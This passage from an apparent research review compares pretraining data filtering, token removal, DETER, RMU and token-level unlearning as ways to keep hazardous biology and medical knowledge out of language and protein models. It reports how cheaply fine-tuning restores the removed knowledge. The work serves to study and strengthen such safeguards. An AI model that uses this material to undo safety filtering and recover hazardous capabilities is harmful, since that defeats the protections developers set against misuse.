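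Filtering out knowledge can fail too. OpenAI said it had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for its open-weight model gpt-oss, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites a study by Wallace and others that found the filtering ineffective. Outsiders can't tell what went wrong without details of the filter.

### Counting the tokens needed to catch up

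Rathi and Radford estimated the compute slowdown and also measured how well the filtering in their medical models withstood fine-tuning. They trained each filtered model further on medical papers and counted the tokens it needed to predict such papers as well as the unfiltered model did.

They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method for finished models. RMU trains the model so that text on the unwanted subject produces random-looking activity in its middle layers, while other text produces the same activity as before.

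How little a model appears to know before an attack is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the knowledge. RMU looked like the strongest method before the attack, with a loss on medical text about three times that of the model trained with token removal, but its loss fell steeply within the first few steps of fine-tuning. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, undoing loss masking took 3 times as many, and undoing token removal took 13 times as many.

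The effect of token removal lasted about four times as long as that of loss masking. This supports the earlier suspicion that a model learns something about medical words from reading them as context, even if it never learns to predict them.

### Training against the removed documents

DETER, the method of Glarou and Jaggi, uses some of the documents that a filter would normally discard as negative examples. They first removed the most medical fifth of the corpus. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they trained for one step to raise the model's loss on the most medical of the removed documents. This added about 2% to the computation.

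Such a step reverses an ordinary training step, so it pushes hard even against a token that is already improbable. For a token with probability 0.01, the push is 0.99, compared with 0.01 under the unlikelihood loss.

Pushing down a token's probability with a force that hardly weakens can easily ruin a finished model. Glarou and Jaggi think it works during pretraining because the ordinary training steps keep supporting useful predictions elsewhere. They also tried six other objectives, including one that stops pushing once a token is less likely than it would be under random guessing. The plain objective gave the best balance between durability and general loss.

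The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Parameters | Document filter | Document filter and RMU | Token removal | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

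In the largest model, DETER needed 20.4 times as many tokens as document filtering, and token removal needed 2.2 times as many. As a side effect, DETER raised the loss on biology exam answers by 0.59, more than document filtering did but less than token removal did. But in the smallest model, it damaged biology more than either of the other methods.

The timing of the suppression mattered more than the objective. When Glarou and Jaggi applied the same suppression to the same documents after training, in a model with 521 million parameters, undoing it took only 6% more tokens than undoing filtering alone. When they applied it during pretraining, undoing it took 13.5 times as many tokens as undoing filtering alone. Starting 60% of the way through pretraining made the suppression last slightly longer still, but hurt the model more on biology.

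A high loss was misleading in another case too. Training software keeps running averages of past updates, and DETER keeps separate averages for its ordinary and suppressing steps. When both kinds of step shared one set in a model with 224 million parameters, medical loss rose three times as much, but the protection wore off sooner and the damage to biology was far greater.

All these amounts of text are small. At roughly three quarters of a word per token, the largest filtered model caught up after training on about as much text as one short novel, and the DETER model after about twenty, which is still only 0.01% of the pretraining text. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model only once and did not compare DETER with gradient routing, which deletes the parameters that learned the unwanted subject.

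### Why the two sets of figures differ

The two medical studies used the same corpus and nearly the same test, but their figures look quite different. The table shows how many tokens each study's largest models needed to catch up, as a multiple of the number needed after document filtering.

| Method | Rathi and Radford, 1.8 billion parameters | Glarou and Jaggi, 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
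| RMU | 0.67 | 1.47 |
| Document filtering | 1 | 1 |
| Loss masking | 2 | not tested |
| Token removal | 8.7 | 2.2 |
| DETER | not tested | 20.4 |

The RMU results probably differ because the starting models did. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model they had already filtered, so the filter's protection remained when RMU's wore off. Rathi and Radford appear to have applied it to an unfiltered model, which would explain why RMU did worse than filtering.

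For token removal, one cause is the strictness of the document filter it is compared with, because a stricter filter makes the advantage of token removal look smaller. Glarou and Jaggi set their filter to catch 99% of medical documents, although more than half of what it removed was not medical. Rathi and Radford balanced recall against precision. With Glarou and Jaggi's classifier, a balanced threshold would have left 15% of the medical documents in the corpus.

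Model size probably contributed as well. Token removal's advantage grew from 1.3-fold to 2.2-fold between Glarou and Jaggi's smallest and largest models, and Rathi and Radford's model was larger still. The studies also used different training algorithms. But Glarou and Jaggi hid more tokens than a balanced token filter would have, which should have helped token removal in their study. Token removal still outperformed document filtering in both studies.

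### When a model has recovered

These filtered models caught up after 100,000 tokens, while the *Deep Ignorance* models resisted 305 million. Size and subject may explain part of the gap, but the studies also measured different things. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether a model could answer questions, while the medical studies tested how well it predicted the text of papers.

A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and phrasing, without learning much medicine. Glarou and Jaggi measured each model's loss on medical exam answers when it had just caught up at predicting papers. The table shows how much higher this loss was than the unfiltered model's, for models with 521 million parameters.

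| Method | Before fine-tuning | After catching up on papers |
|---|---|---|
| Document filter | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| Document filter and RMU | 5.35 | 1.63 |
| Token removal | 2.64 | 2.34 |
| DETER | 5.33 | 2.32 |

After fine-tuning, the document-filtered model predicted papers as well as the unfiltered one, but its exam answers had not improved. The number of tokens needed to match the losses therefore probably understates how long filtering keeps the knowledge out. Part of the remaining gap in exam performance may come from the fine-tuning itself, which also raised the loss on exam questions in other subjects.

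The exam results also narrow DETER's lead. Once DETER had caught up on papers, its loss on medical exam answers was about the same as token removal's, although it had taken nearly nine times as much fine-tuning to catch up.

### Filtering models of proteins

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and these models learn to fill in hidden parts of the chain. Researchers use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Maiwald and colleagues trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, and for some they removed all viral proteins from the training data.

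This filtering mainly weakened predictions for viral proteins, and the effect grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered versions improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. The 36% figure is uncertain, with a range of 13–60%.

Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance. Even for the largest model, the computing time cost less than $80. Most of the relevant sequences are public, so finding suitable data is not much of an obstacle. The researchers conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself and that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data. Filtering out some virus families had little effect on the model's performance on others, which suggests that a model can't easily make up for data it lacks.

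The compute needed for recovery rose with model size, from about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations at 650 million parameters to at least 14 × 10¹⁸ at 3 billion. Larger models also needed a larger share of their original training data to recover, whereas Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed a smaller share. Part of this disagreement arises because Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text. The same number of fine-tuning tokens is therefore a smaller share for a larger language model.

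### Unlearning selected tokens

Developers who have already trained a model on unwanted text can also choose which tokens to unlearn. Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, score each token in an answer by how much its probability changes when they hide the nouns in the question. If the question is where a certain novelist was born, hiding the nouns should strongly affect the name of the city but hardly affect the words "was born in". They combine this with the model's uncertainty about the token:

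score = 0.7 × change in log-probability + 0.3 × uncertainty

Both parts run from 0 to 1. The developer then unlearns only the tokens with the highest scores, or gives every token a weight that rises with its score. Wu and Zhou report that this removed more of the targeted knowledge and did less damage to other abilities than treating all tokens alike.

More precise targeting does not necessarily make unlearning last longer. The method still changes a finished model, as do RMU and the late version of DETER's push, and both of those were easy to reverse.

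### Restoring knowledge on purpose

Developers may want to put knowledge back, because vaccine researchers need some of the same biology as weapon makers. Rathi and Radford suggest offering the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. The developer could make the complete model by training the filtered one further on the missing text instead of starting from scratch, since most of the benefit of filtering comes from the early part of training.

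A filtered model can still use facts given in its prompt, and EleutherAI proposes using this weakness for the same purpose. A company could connect the model to a database of sensitive research only when a trusted user is asking. This avoids the need for a second model, but it works only while the company controls both the model and the database.
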